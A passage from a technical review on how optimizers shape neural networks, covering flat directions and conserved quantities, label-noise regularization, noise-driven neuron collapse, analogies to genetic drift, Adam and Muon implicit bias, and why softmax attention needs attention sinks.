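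In ten instruction-tuned models, the group of directions with the most variation had an effective size of about four dimensions, which did not grow with the width of the stream. When Guda scrambled these directions at every step of text generation, 64% of the outputs differed from the original at the first token. Scrambling the next group changed the text after about five or six tokens, and scrambling 12 random directions changed it after about 23.

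These results do not contradict the work on Adam. Rotating the stream also rotates the vocabulary vectors, so Guda's ordering stays the same. The ordering is therefore not evidence about fixed channels, and unlike them it is tied to the prediction, which the loss depends on. Some of the evidence is also less striking than it looks. The reference direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation, but in 4,096 dimensions two random directions are usually within a degree or two of perpendicular. Guda acknowledges that the random scrambling is an imperfect control and that the groups are cuts through a continuum. Scrambling directions that vary a lot should change the output sooner than scrambling ones that vary little, whether or not those directions are related to the prediction.

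## Whether training noise acts like genetic drift

Rotating the residual stream is one of many ways to change a network's weights without changing its loss. If gradient noise acted like genetic drift, it would move the weights at random along these flat directions, and some of a trained network's structure would result from that random movement. Theory mostly predicts otherwise. SGD's noise has no component along many flat directions, and the movement that does occur tends to be toward a particular region of weight space.

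### Where flat directions come from

Many flat directions come from the architecture and exist whatever the training data. A ReLU neuron sums its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, rescales each neuron's input to a standard spread across the batch, which cancels any change in the overall size of the incoming weights. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect.

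Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. Such swaps produce separate equivalent points in weight space rather than a flat direction.

Other flat directions exist because a network has more weights than it needs. Each training example that a network fits exactly puts one condition on its weights, so a network with *D* weights that fits *n* examples usually has a surface of *D* − *n* dimensions where the loss is zero. If a network with a million weights fits 50,000 examples, its weights could move in 950,000 independent directions without losing the fit.

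### What gradient flow conserves

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) show that it conserves one quantity for each of the architectural flat directions above, much as symmetries in physics lead to conserved quantities. The loss is constant along each of these directions, so the gradient has no component along them.

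| Source of the flat direction | Conserved by gradient flow | Effect of weight decay | Effect of finite steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | sum of the weights that feed the scores | shrinks it | none |
| Batch normalisation | length of the incoming weight vector | shrinks it | lengthens it |
| ReLU | squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights | shrinks it | raises or lowers it |

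These symmetries do not depend on the data, so gradient noise has no component along the symmetry directions either. This is a serious problem for the comparison with drift.

Finite steps still change a conserved quantity somewhat, because the surface on which it stays constant is curved and each step is straight. With batch normalisation, the gradient is always perpendicular to the weight vector, so every gradient step lengthens the vector. For example, a step of 0.5 at a right angle to the vector (3, 4) increases its length from 5 to √25.25, or about 5.02. Weight decay shortens the vector again. When the two effects balance, the vector turns by about √(2ηλ) radians per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ of 0.0001, this is about a quarter of a degree, whatever the network is learning. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021)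 compares the resulting behaviour to RMSProp, since a weight vector that has received large gradients becomes longer and then turns less for a step of the same size.

Kunin and colleagues tested their equations on VGG-16, an image classifier, and the predictions matched the measurements almost perfectly. Only the softmax sums can be predicted in advance, because the other formulas need gradient sizes recorded during training. The test confirms how these quantities change in a realistic network but doesn't predict their final values.

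### A model with two weights

The simplest model with a flat direction is f(x) = a·b·x. Suppose the data require ab = 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 fits perfectly, and the network can slide along it by increasing *a* and reducing *b*. Writing *r* for the error ab − 1, a step of gradient descent is

a ← a − η r b and b ← b − η r a.

Squaring the new values and subtracting gives an exact rule for the imbalance between the two weights:

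new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) × (1 − η²r²).

With infinitely small steps the last factor has no effect, so gradient flow conserves the imbalance a² − b². Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, it keeps the imbalance at 4 and ends at about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49.

The loss is flatter at some points on the curve than at others. Its sharpness, meaning its largest curvature in any direction, is a² + b², which is about 4.47 where gradient flow stops and 2 at a = b = 1, the flattest point on this branch.

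With label noise, the target at each step is randomly 1 + δ or 1 − δ. The error no longer disappears when ab reaches 1, so the imbalance keeps shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.01 and δ of 0.5, the product gets close to 1 in about 100 steps, and the imbalance then halves roughly every 27,000 steps. The weights gradually move along the curve to a = b. Weight decay with λ = ηδ²/2, here 0.00125, would shrink the imbalance at the same rate.

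The random signs of the noise don't affect the direction of this movement, because the rule contains only the square of the error. Under genetic drift, a neutral variant carried by half of a population is equally likely to become more or less common, whereas the imbalance between *a* and *b* can only shrink unless the steps are enormous. Biased mutation is a closer biological comparison. Hydrophobic amino acids build up on the hidden surfaces of paired proteins because mutation tends to add them, not because they help.

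Large steps can have a similar effect without noise. Gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and the weights then oscillate across the valley. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, show that in the two-weight model these oscillations always push the weights towards balance, but stop once the weights reach a stable point. With a learning rate of 0.5, a run that starts at a = 2 and b = 0 has an initial imbalance of 4 and a final imbalance of about 1.68. By their formula, the final imbalance at this learning rate can be anything up to 3.46. They derive similar rules for larger two-layer models, but have not yet worked out how many of the conserved quantities survive.

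The training loss favoured the balanced solution only if the loss is averaged over the noise in the weights. At the weights themselves, the loss is the same all along the curve, so balance is incidental. But noise keeps moving the weights around the curve, and a movement of a given size raises the loss more where the loss is sharper. Random movements of typical size *s* in each weight raise the average loss by about 2.2s² at the unbalanced point and 1.0s² at the balanced one. In this sense, noisy training favours solutions that tolerate random changes to the weights, as selection under frequent mutation can favour genomes that tolerate mutations.

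### Label noise in larger models

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019). They showed that SGD with label noise and squared error settles at a zero-error solution only if no neighbouring zero-error solution has a lower penalty. The penalty is the squared size of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, averaged over the training examples. In the two-weight model, it is a² + b².

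They also trained two-layer ReLU networks to fit 12 points on a graph. Without label noise, five random starts gave five different curves through the points. With label noise, the networks settled on simple curves that ran straight through any points in a line. The loss fell quickly, but the curves became simple much later, as in the two-weight model.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis to longer runs and larger steps. They showed that training with label noise behaves as if the loss had an extra penalty on sharpness, with strength ησ²/B, where η is the learning rate, σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. Ordinary SGD that starts at a zero-error solution stays there, even if the solution is poor, because every example's gradient is zero.

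Real training rarely includes deliberate label noise, so how much these results matter in practice depends on how closely ordinary data resemble it. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to plain SGD on a data set that contains each example twice, with conflicting labels. They suggest that any data too hard to fit exactly might have a similar effect. Text is a plausible case, since the same words can be continued in many ways, but their theorem does not cover it.

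*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) is the paper most directly relevant to drift. It describes how SGD with a very small learning rate moves along a surface of minima for any kind of noise. Noise along the surface produces a random walk, while noise across it can create a steady push along the surface. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights wander at random with a pull towards flatter places. If the noise comes from noisy labels, there is a steady push but no random walk, because label noise is proportional to the curvature, which is zero along the surface.

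Whether SGD drifts therefore depends on how much of its noise points along the minima. None of it points along the flat directions that come from the architecture. But a direction could also be flat only on average, with some examples pushing a weight up and others pushing it down equally strongly. Each batch would then move the weight up or down at random, which would be very close to drift. The theorems don't establish how often this happens in large networks, so it has to be measured.

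The steady push can also help a model perform better on new data. Li and colleagues study a model that must find the few inputs that matter among *d* candidates. If κ of them matter, training with label noise requires a number of examples proportional to κ ln *d*, while gradient descent from a large starting point requires a number proportional to *d*. For 10 relevant inputs among 10,000, κ ln *d* is about 92. The label noise simplifies the model even though the training loss does not favor the simpler solution.

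### When noise removes neurons

Noise can also keep a network's loss higher than it needs to be. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that SGD cannot leave some regions of weight space once it is inside them. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, the gradient of each is zero for every example, at least for the usual activation functions, so the neuron stays dead. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, any of the 1,000 could be dead, and any of the 499,500 pairs could be identical.

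SGD is unlikely to land exactly on such a region by accident, but noise can pull it in. Near zero, a weight's gradient noise is roughly proportional to the weight itself, so each step multiplies the weight by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average weight grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.9, so a typical weight shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size after 100 steps. The average grows only because a few runs draw unusually many factors of 1.5.

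For a single weight, Chen and colleagues give the exact condition for this collapse. Let *c* be how sharply the loss curves downward as the weight leaves zero, so that a large *c* means a strong benefit from leaving. If the noise in one example's gradient is *k* times the weight, the weight is drawn to zero when

c < ηk² / (2B).

With a learning rate of 0.1, *k* = 1 and *c* = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.05 at a batch size of 1, and the weight collapses. At a batch size of 10 it is 0.005, and the weight escapes. SGD can therefore settle at a saddle point or even a local maximum of the loss. Chen and colleagues credit Ziyin and colleagues with observing this earlier.

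Chen and colleagues also report vanished and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks. This agrees with the theory, but weight decay also removes neurons that contribute little, so vanished neurons alone are weak evidence that noise was the cause. The theory approximates SGD as a continuous random process.

Here noise removes neurons that would have helped, whereas in animals and plants Lynch describes useless structure accumulating. Bacteria are a better comparison, if Lynch is right that mutation tends to shrink their genomes. In both networks and genomes, random change can outweigh a weak benefit, but whether structure is then gained or lost depends on which way the random changes are biased.

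### Random mutation as gradient descent

The best-known mathematical link between evolution and training is the proof by Whitelam and colleagues. Their algorithm mutates one network by adding a small random number, with standard deviation σ, to each weight. It always accepts the mutation if the loss falls, and accepts it with probability e^(−βΔ) if the loss rises by Δ. A larger β makes it less likely to accept mutations that raise the loss.

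In the proof for one weight and a loss with slope *g*, mutations up and down the slope are equally common. The algorithm accepts every downhill move but rejects a fraction of about βgε of the uphill moves of size ε. Without rejections the average change would be zero, so the rejections make it −½βσ²g, which is a gradient descent step with learning rate βσ²/2. Each change also has a random part with variance σ², so the process is gradient descent plus noise.

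The noise is large compared with the useful movement, which is the average over many runs. With β = 1,000, σ = 0.0001 and a slope of 1, the average movement is 0.000005 per step and the random movement is 0.0001. The average movement grows in proportion to the number of steps and the random movement only with its square root, so they become equal after 400 steps. Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks of up to 7,489 weights. Single runs with this kind of noise looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely.

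The equivalence between gradient descent and mutation with selection is exact only for infinitely small mutations, and it concerns a single network rather than a population. Most importantly for drift, the mutation noise is equally strong in every direction, and the algorithm always accepts mutations in directions where the loss is flat. Its weights therefore wander in those directions, but SGD's do not. The proof shows that mutation and selection can imitate gradient descent, but it is not evidence that SGD drifts.

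Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, use a model from population genetics instead. Their algorithm tries *N* random changes to a network and keeps the best. As *N* grows and the changes shrink, the chosen change approaches the SGD step on average. They compare the errors of a finite population to extra noise in SGD and suggest that this gives neutral drift a role. But the model assumes that *N* times the selection coefficient is much greater than 1, where drift has little effect.

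The population would also have to be enormous. In three dimensions, a quarter of all directions lie within 60 degrees of the best one, but in 100 dimensions fewer than one in a million do. Neural networks have far more than 100 dimensions.

### Whether training has a drift barrier

Training would have a counterpart to Lynch's drift barrier if noise could erase small enough improvements, and Chen and colleagues' condition describes such a case. The remaining problem is to find what in training corresponds to the effective population size, Ne.

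The noise in the algorithm of Whitelam and colleagues closely resembles genetic drift. By Kimura's formula, a population replaces a worse variant with a better one e^(4Ne·s) times as readily as the reverse. In the algorithm, the same ratio is e^(βΔ) for two states whose losses differ by Δ. So if lower loss counts as higher fitness, β takes the place of 4Ne. For a difference of 0.001 in loss, the better state is about 2.7 times as common as the worse one in the long run when β = 1,000, and about 22,000 times as common when β = 10,000.

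For SGD, the natural candidate for effective population size (Ne) is the batch size divided by the learning rate, B/η. If each example's gradient noise had variance σ² in every direction, SGD would behave like the algorithm with β = 2B/(ησ²). Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate would then act like doubling Ne. The same ratio sets the threshold for collapse, and its inverse appears in Damian and colleagues' penalty on sharpness. These three separate calculations agree on how noise should scale, but none of them measures an effective population size, and the assumption of equal noise in every direction is false for the flat directions described above.

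Weight decay creates another barrier. Suppose a network uses a separate pair of weights for each feature, and the best value for their product is *y*. With weight decay λ under plain gradient descent, the product settles at y − λ, or at zero if *y* is smaller than λ. Fitting the feature would lower the loss by y²/2, so the network drops any feature that would lower it by less than λ²/2, which is 0.005 when λ is 0.1. This threshold doesn't depend on batch size or noise, so it resembles selection against extra DNA more than drift.

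The noise level usually falls towards the end of training, because researchers lower the learning rate. This raises B/η, as if a population were expanding. A neuron that noise was holding near zero could then grow again, but slowly. A weight that has shrunk to 10⁻¹⁰ and grows by 1% per step needs about 2,300 steps to get back to 1. If training ends before then, the network lacks a feature that its final noise level would have allowed it to keep.

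A direct test would train the same network with several batch sizes B and check whether the size of the smallest features it keeps is proportional to 1/B. Varying the batch size would be better than varying the learning rate, because the learning rate also affects oscillations that occur without noise.

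## How far the optimizer decides which solution a network learns

Besides moving a network along flat directions, the optimizer may affect which function the network learns, because many quite different functions can fit the same training data. If so, some of what the network has learned is incidental, because the loss did not favour it over the alternatives. Researchers have worked out this effect in detail for linear classifiers, and several groups have looked for it in trained networks.

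### Margins in linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Let *z* be this total, with its sign flipped for examples of the negative class, so that a positive *z* means a correct prediction. The logistic loss of an example is log(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights gets every training example right. Doubling those weights doubles every *z* and lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. In the long run, only the direction of the weight vector (the ratios between the weights) matters.

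A classifier's margin is the smallest *z* among the training examples, divided by the size of the weight vector. Size can be measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or by the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute weight. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest L2 margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends towards the direction with the largest L∞ margin.

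Gradient descent and Adam can learn different solutions from a single training example with features (2, 1) and a positive label. Suppose both start from zero. The gradient always points along the example, so gradient descent learns weights in the ratio 2 to 1. Adam's rescaling cancels the factor of 2, so it learns equal weights.

| Optimizer | Weights, up to scale | L2 margin | L∞ margin | Total for a new input (1, −1.5) |
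|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Adam | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 3 | −0.5 |

Both classifiers get the training example right, and both can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero if their weights are large enough, but they put the new input in opposite classes.

The result for gradient descent assumes fixed input features, no weight decay and small enough steps. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the starting weights don't affect the final direction. But training approaches that direction slowly. After *t* steps, the remaining gap is proportional to 1/log *t*, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves it.

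The result for Adam assumes that each step uses the whole training set, that the learning rate falls over time, and that ε, the small constant in Adam's denominator, is zero. But in practice ε is usually about 10⁻⁸. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients become much smaller than any fixed ε, so the denominator becomes almost constant. Adam then behaves like gradient descent and tends towards the largest L2 margin.

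Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, Adam's steps start to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)². The classifier takes far longer to change, because the weights are already large by then and later steps barely change their direction. The number of steps needed to reach a given L2 margin grows as a power of 1/ε. If the unknown constants were all 1, Adam's steps would start to resemble gradient descent's after about 340 iterations, and the classifier would change after about 10¹⁶. The L∞ margin is therefore the better description for a run of practical length, at least when each step uses all the data.

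The solution Adam tends towards depends on the batch size and the data as well as on the update rule. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, using one example per step, converges to the solution with the largest L2 margin.

### The margin for Muon

Muon works on whole weight matrices, so the comparison needs a classifier whose weights form a matrix, such as one with a row for each class. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that an idealised Muon without momentum tends towards the largest spectral-norm margin on separable data. They assumed a falling learning rate and an exact singular value decomposition at every step.

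Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) found in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that Muon as people usually run it behaves differently from Muon with an exact decomposition. The usual version divides the gradient by its norm plus a constant of 10⁻⁷, then approximates the decomposition with five rounds of a polynomial. Once the gradient is tiny compared with that constant, each round multiplies its input by a nearly fixed number. The step is then nearly proportional to the gradient, and Muon tends towards the largest L2 margin.

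A single training input, a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, illustrates the cases. Maximizing the spectral-norm margin gives the two entries equal weight, and maximizing the L2 margin weights them 2 to 1. If the constant is zero and the number of rounds is fixed, the weighting can differ from both. With a simpler cubic polynomial, one round gives a ratio of about 1.57 to 1 and two rounds give 1.22 to 1.

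With default settings, Muon starts to act like gradient descent only when the gradient's size falls to roughly 10⁻¹⁰. Language models should never reach that point, because text can't be predicted perfectly, so their loss stays well above zero. For the same reason, none of these margin theorems applies directly to a language model. The theorems prove that the optimizer can determine the solution in a simple case, but its effect on a large network has to be measured.

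### Which features trained networks use

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared SGD and Adam on tasks that offer both a simple cue and a complex one. In the first, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. Swapping the colours at test time shows whether a network relied on the patch. In the second, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit was 95% correlated with it. The third used 50 binary inputs. A complex rule on eight of them determined the label, and a simple rule on one input usually agreed with it.

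| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Patches: accuracy with the colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Patches: agreement with a linear model | 95.5% | 84% |
| Vehicles: accuracy on the worst combination of digit and vehicle | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Vehicles: the same after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Binary inputs: correlation with the complex rule after refitting | 0.51 | 0.87 |
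| Binary inputs: correlation with the simple rule after refitting | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The networks trained with Adam relied more on the complex cue in every task. The refitting results show that the optimizer can affect which information a network uses more than which information it contains. On the vehicle images, the SGD network got almost every image in its worst group wrong, but its inner layers held enough information about vehicles for a new last layer to reach 71%. The comparison on binary inputs is the most convincing, because Vasudeva and colleagues evaluated both networks at about the same training loss.

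SGD's bias toward simple solutions can also help. In theory for simplified networks, SGD learns the strongest pattern first and then the weaker ones in turn, whereas idealised Muon learns them all at the same rate. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) tested the consequences with a small network with seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the task was always to map those numbers to the same four vectors. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-channel pairs.

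Both networks fitted the training pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers for the 35 pairs it had never seen, while the one trained with idealised Muon did not. The SGD network's shared layer used about four directions, one for each number, while the Muon network's used many more. The two networks learned different mechanisms despite having the same architecture, data and final training loss. Both networks were tiny, however, and had no nonlinearities.

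Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers. The training data contained steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The version trained with SGD handled steps of −2 nearly as well as steps of 2, while the version trained with Muon did badly on −2. SGD's solution relied mainly on one attention head, and Muon's used both more equally.

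They also repeated the test of simple cues by brightening one pixel in each digit image, at a position that gave away the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did and performed better on images without the pixel. When it was brighter, Muon performed better. This explains why Vasudeva and colleagues saw SGD do worse. SGD learns the stronger cue first, which helps if that cue carries over to new data.

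### Comparisons at larger scale

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both optimizers to train image classifiers and GPT-2 models of 124 million and 354 million parameters. They kept the architecture, data and training budget the same and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer. The models trained with Muon performed better on corrupted images and misspelled text, and adapted better to new tasks.

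Ruan and colleagues also measured the effective rank of each layer's activations, which is roughly the number of directions that the activations use. If σᵢ is the stretch along direction *i*, and qᵢ is σᵢ² as a share of the total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ).

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38. The smaller GPT-2's effective rank, averaged over layers, was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. In an image transformer, it was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam.

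These differences are large, but they may not reflect a difference in mechanism, for two reasons. Ruan and colleagues matched the training budget rather than the loss, so a Muon model may have richer activations simply because it is further along in training. They prove that Muon has a higher effective rank at the same loss, but only for a one-layer classifier with an idealised data set. Effective rank is also very sensitive to a few directions in which activations are very large, so outlier channels like those Adam produces would lower it even if the rest of the activations were the same.

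A higher effective rank is not always better. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three image tasks in sequence, starting from the same initial weights for each optimizer. They compared SGD, a version of Adam, and Shampoo, which also accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. The Shampoo networks forgot the least about earlier tasks, and the one whose activations the team examined had the lowest effective rank. The team tuned each optimizer separately and stopped training according to test error, so they did not compare the networks at equal loss, and they describe their examples as closer to thought experiments.

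As with Adam, the effect of Muon depends on the batch size. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that noise from small batches can make Muon learn strong features before weak ones, as SGD does. Smaller batches also gave lower effective ranks in the paper's vision and language models. The claim that Muon learns many features at once is therefore incomplete without the batch size.

Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, reports a difference between optimizers at matched validation loss in a transformer of 51 million parameters. Under AdamW, which is Adam with separate weight decay, a single direction accounted for about 80% of the squared distance the weights in each layer had moved. Xu reports that this pattern disappeared under SGD. This difference is in the path of the weights, and two networks can take different paths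 to similar mechanisms, so it is only weak evidence about what either of them learned.

### Networks found by guessing

The opposing view is that the architecture and the distribution of initial weights largely determine which solution a network learns, because they make some functions far more common than others among randomly initialized networks. If most of the networks that fit the data compute similar functions, any reasonable optimizer will find one of these networks.

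One can test the optimizer's influence by comparing trained networks with networks found without an optimizer, by drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only those that fit the training set. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Chris Mingard and colleagues estimated how often SGD and random sampling each arrive at each function when the fit to the training set is perfect, for several standard architectures and data sets. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and a tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias towards functions that generalise, although it has smaller effects.

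In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues trained networks by guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, and by other search methods that use no gradients. On small training sets, the resulting networks were about as accurate on new data as networks trained with SGD. Larger sets are hard to test this way. If a random network had an even chance of getting each of 50 two-class examples right, only about one draw in 10¹⁵ would fit them all.

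This argument depends on how many of the solutions agree, as the example with one training point shows. Half of all directions for the two weights classify (2, 1) correctly. Of these, 54% put the new input (1, −1.5) in the positive class and 46% in the negative class. Guess and check therefore picks each class about half the time, while gradient descent always picks one and Adam always picks the other. The optimizer matters a great deal in a linear model with little data, but it would matter much less in a network where 99% of the solutions agreed.

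Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein reported a more mixed result in 2024, again with small training sets. Making a network wider improved its accuracy on new data when they trained it with SGD, but not when they sampled its weights at random, so the improvement came from SGD. Making a network deeper reduced accuracy about equally with both methods, which suggests that the architecture was responsible.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two sides measured different things. Guess-and-check studies mostly compare predictions on new examples of the same kind as the training data. On a simple task with clusters of points, Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent on such examples. With the coloured patches swapped, Adam's advantage over SGD was 19 points. Two networks can agree on nearly all ordinary inputs while relying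 on different cues, and the difference shows only when the cues conflict.

Architecture and optimizer are also not always separate causes, though the two sides treat them that way. Suppose each weight is the square of another number, and gradient descent adjusts that number. With small steps, each weight then moves at a rate proportional to its own size, so small weights tend to stay small. An optimizer that multiplies each weight's step by the weight's size has the same effect without changing the architecture. Pascanu and colleagues use this equivalence to argue that researchers could design optimizers that produce sparse networks. They concede that it also counts against their argument, since researchers could build the same bias into the model instead.

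### A test that could separate the two views

A better experiment would train one architecture on the same data with several optimizers, stopping each run at the same training loss. Where the task is small enough, it would also include networks sampled by guess and check. Each optimizer would need several random starts, because a difference between Adam and Muon means little if two Adam runs differ as much. The researchers could then compare mechanisms by testing inputs on which two cues disagree, for example, or by changing the same internal feature in each network and measuring the effect on its output. If the sampled networks used the same mechanisms as the trained ones, the architecture and data would be enough to explain those mechanisms. If each optimizer reliably produced a different mechanism, the choice of optimizer would be part of the explanation.

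The seven-source experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues comes closest to this design, but it has no randomly sampled networks. For language models, the easiest improvement would be to repeat the comparison of Ruan and colleagues but stop each Muon run when it reaches the final loss of the matching Adam run.

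## Whether attention sinks are required by the task

Language models can do well without outlier channels, but a recent proof shows that ordinary softmax attention cannot perform certain tasks without an attention sink.

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described sinks in a 2023 paper on running language models over long streams of text. While it generates text, a model stores vectors for the earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and a long enough stream fills the memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits memory use but discards the first token. According to *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026), Xiao and colleagues found that performance then collapsed, while models that kept their sink tokens stayed stable on texts far longer than any they had trained on. Finished models therefore rely on sinks, but a model trained differently might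 not need them.

### How common sinks are

Kaul and colleagues checked whether the first token received the largest weight from each reading token in each head. In GPT2-Medium (350 million parameters), the first token received the largest weight in 76% of cases and 52% of all attention. In LLaMA models, it received the largest weight in up to 98% of cases.

The figures vary a lot with the model's design and training. In GPT-2 models that Kaul and colleagues trained, the share rose from 49% at 60 million parameters to 65% at 1.4 billion. At 130 million parameters, it was 53% for a GPT-2 model but only 10.5% for a LLaMA-style model. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) trained a standard transformer as large as GPT2-Medium, and its first token received only 11% of the attention.

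Sinks form with every common method of encoding token order, and Kaul and colleagues found weaker ones even in a GPT-2 model without any such encoding. Causal masking determines where the sink forms, because it gives the first token a privileged position. When Kaul and colleagues removed that privilege by letting every token attend to the first ten, one of the ten still became the sink, and each was equally likely to do so.

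### What a sink does for a head

A head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. The score for a pair of tokens is the product of the reading token's query vector and the other token's key vector. The head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so it outputs such an average even when no token is relevant.

A sink gets around this. If the first token has a value vector near zero and receives 95% of the weight, the output is at most about 5% as long as the longest of the other value vectors. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls this a widely discussed explanation, and Wang's measurements support it. In the 350-million-parameter model, the first token's value vector was 36% as long as those of later tokens.

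Ran-Milo describes two examples from finished models. Federico Barbero and colleagues (2025) found a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, a special token that opens every text. Tianyu Guo and colleagues found a head in LLaMA2-7B that has varied attention patterns on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different tokens, and too much blending makes the tokens' vectors nearly identical. If each layer shrank the differences between tokens by 10%, only 3% of the differences would remain after 32 layers. If sinks reduced the shrinkage to 1%, 72% would remain. Deeper networks should then need sinks more, because they mix more often. The rise in sinks with model size that Kaul and colleagues measured is consistent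 with this, but most of their larger models also trained for more steps.

Some sinks do more than switch a head off. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) examined vision transformers, in which the tokens are image patches that can attend to each other in both directions. Some sinks had value vectors less than 20% of the usual length, and setting these to zero made little difference. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and broadcast information by adding nearly the same vector to every token. Removing their contribution changed the network's final representations. A large attention weight is therefore not enough to determine what a sink does.

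### A task that softmax attention cannot do without a sink

Ran-Milo designed a task that resembles the behaviour of the apostrophe head. Each sequence contains a start token, one trigger token and some ordinary tokens. Every token is a vector whose first three entries mark its type and whose remaining entries hold random content, except in the start token, which has no content. At the trigger, the network must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token, and at every other position it must output zero. For the sequence start, A, B, trigger, C, the correct outputs are zero, zero, zero, (A + B + trigger)/3 and zero.

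The main theorem concerns a single softmax layer with one head. For any level of attention below 100%, such as 99%, there is an error threshold such that every network with a smaller error puts at least that much attention on the start token at every position except the trigger, on nearly all inputs.

The proof is by contradiction. At the first position, the head can attend only to the start token and must output zero, so the start token's value vector must be almost zero. Suppose that, on more than a negligible share of inputs, the head at an ordinary position gives some ordinary token a weight of 0.3. In a shorter sequence with only the start token, that ordinary token and the reading token, the weight is still at least 0.3, because removing tokens from a softmax can only raise the weights of those that remain. The output must still be zero, so the ordinary token's value vector must be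 almost zero too. If the network's largest error is 0.001, that vector's length is at most 4 × 0.001 / 0.3, or about 0.013.

This makes the head fail at the trigger, because a token has the same value vector whichever token attends to it. If two ordinary tokens have different content but value vectors near zero, and each is placed between a start token and the same trigger, the correct outputs differ by half the difference between the two tokens. The head's actual outputs contain almost nothing except the trigger's value vector, so they can differ only along that direction. With two or more content entries, some pair of tokens always differs in another direction, and the head must get at least one of them wrong. So away from the trigger, ordinary tokens can have almost no weight, and the start token must have the rest.

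The theorem for deeper networks is weaker. It covers stacks of attention layers with no residual stream or feed-forward layers, and guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some ordinary position. Networks with several heads could also output zero by having one head cancel another. In practice, training still seems to produce sinks. Ran-Milo trained networks with residual connections and up to four layers of four heads, and strong sinks formed in most heads, though one head in the largest network had none. Fesser and colleagues trained single heads to output zero for some tokens and copy others, and training produced a sink rather than value vectors that cancel out.

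Ran-Milo also shows that the task does not need a sink if the attention weights need not sum to one. In ReLU attention, a token at position *i* gives another token the weight

max(score, 0) / (i − 1).

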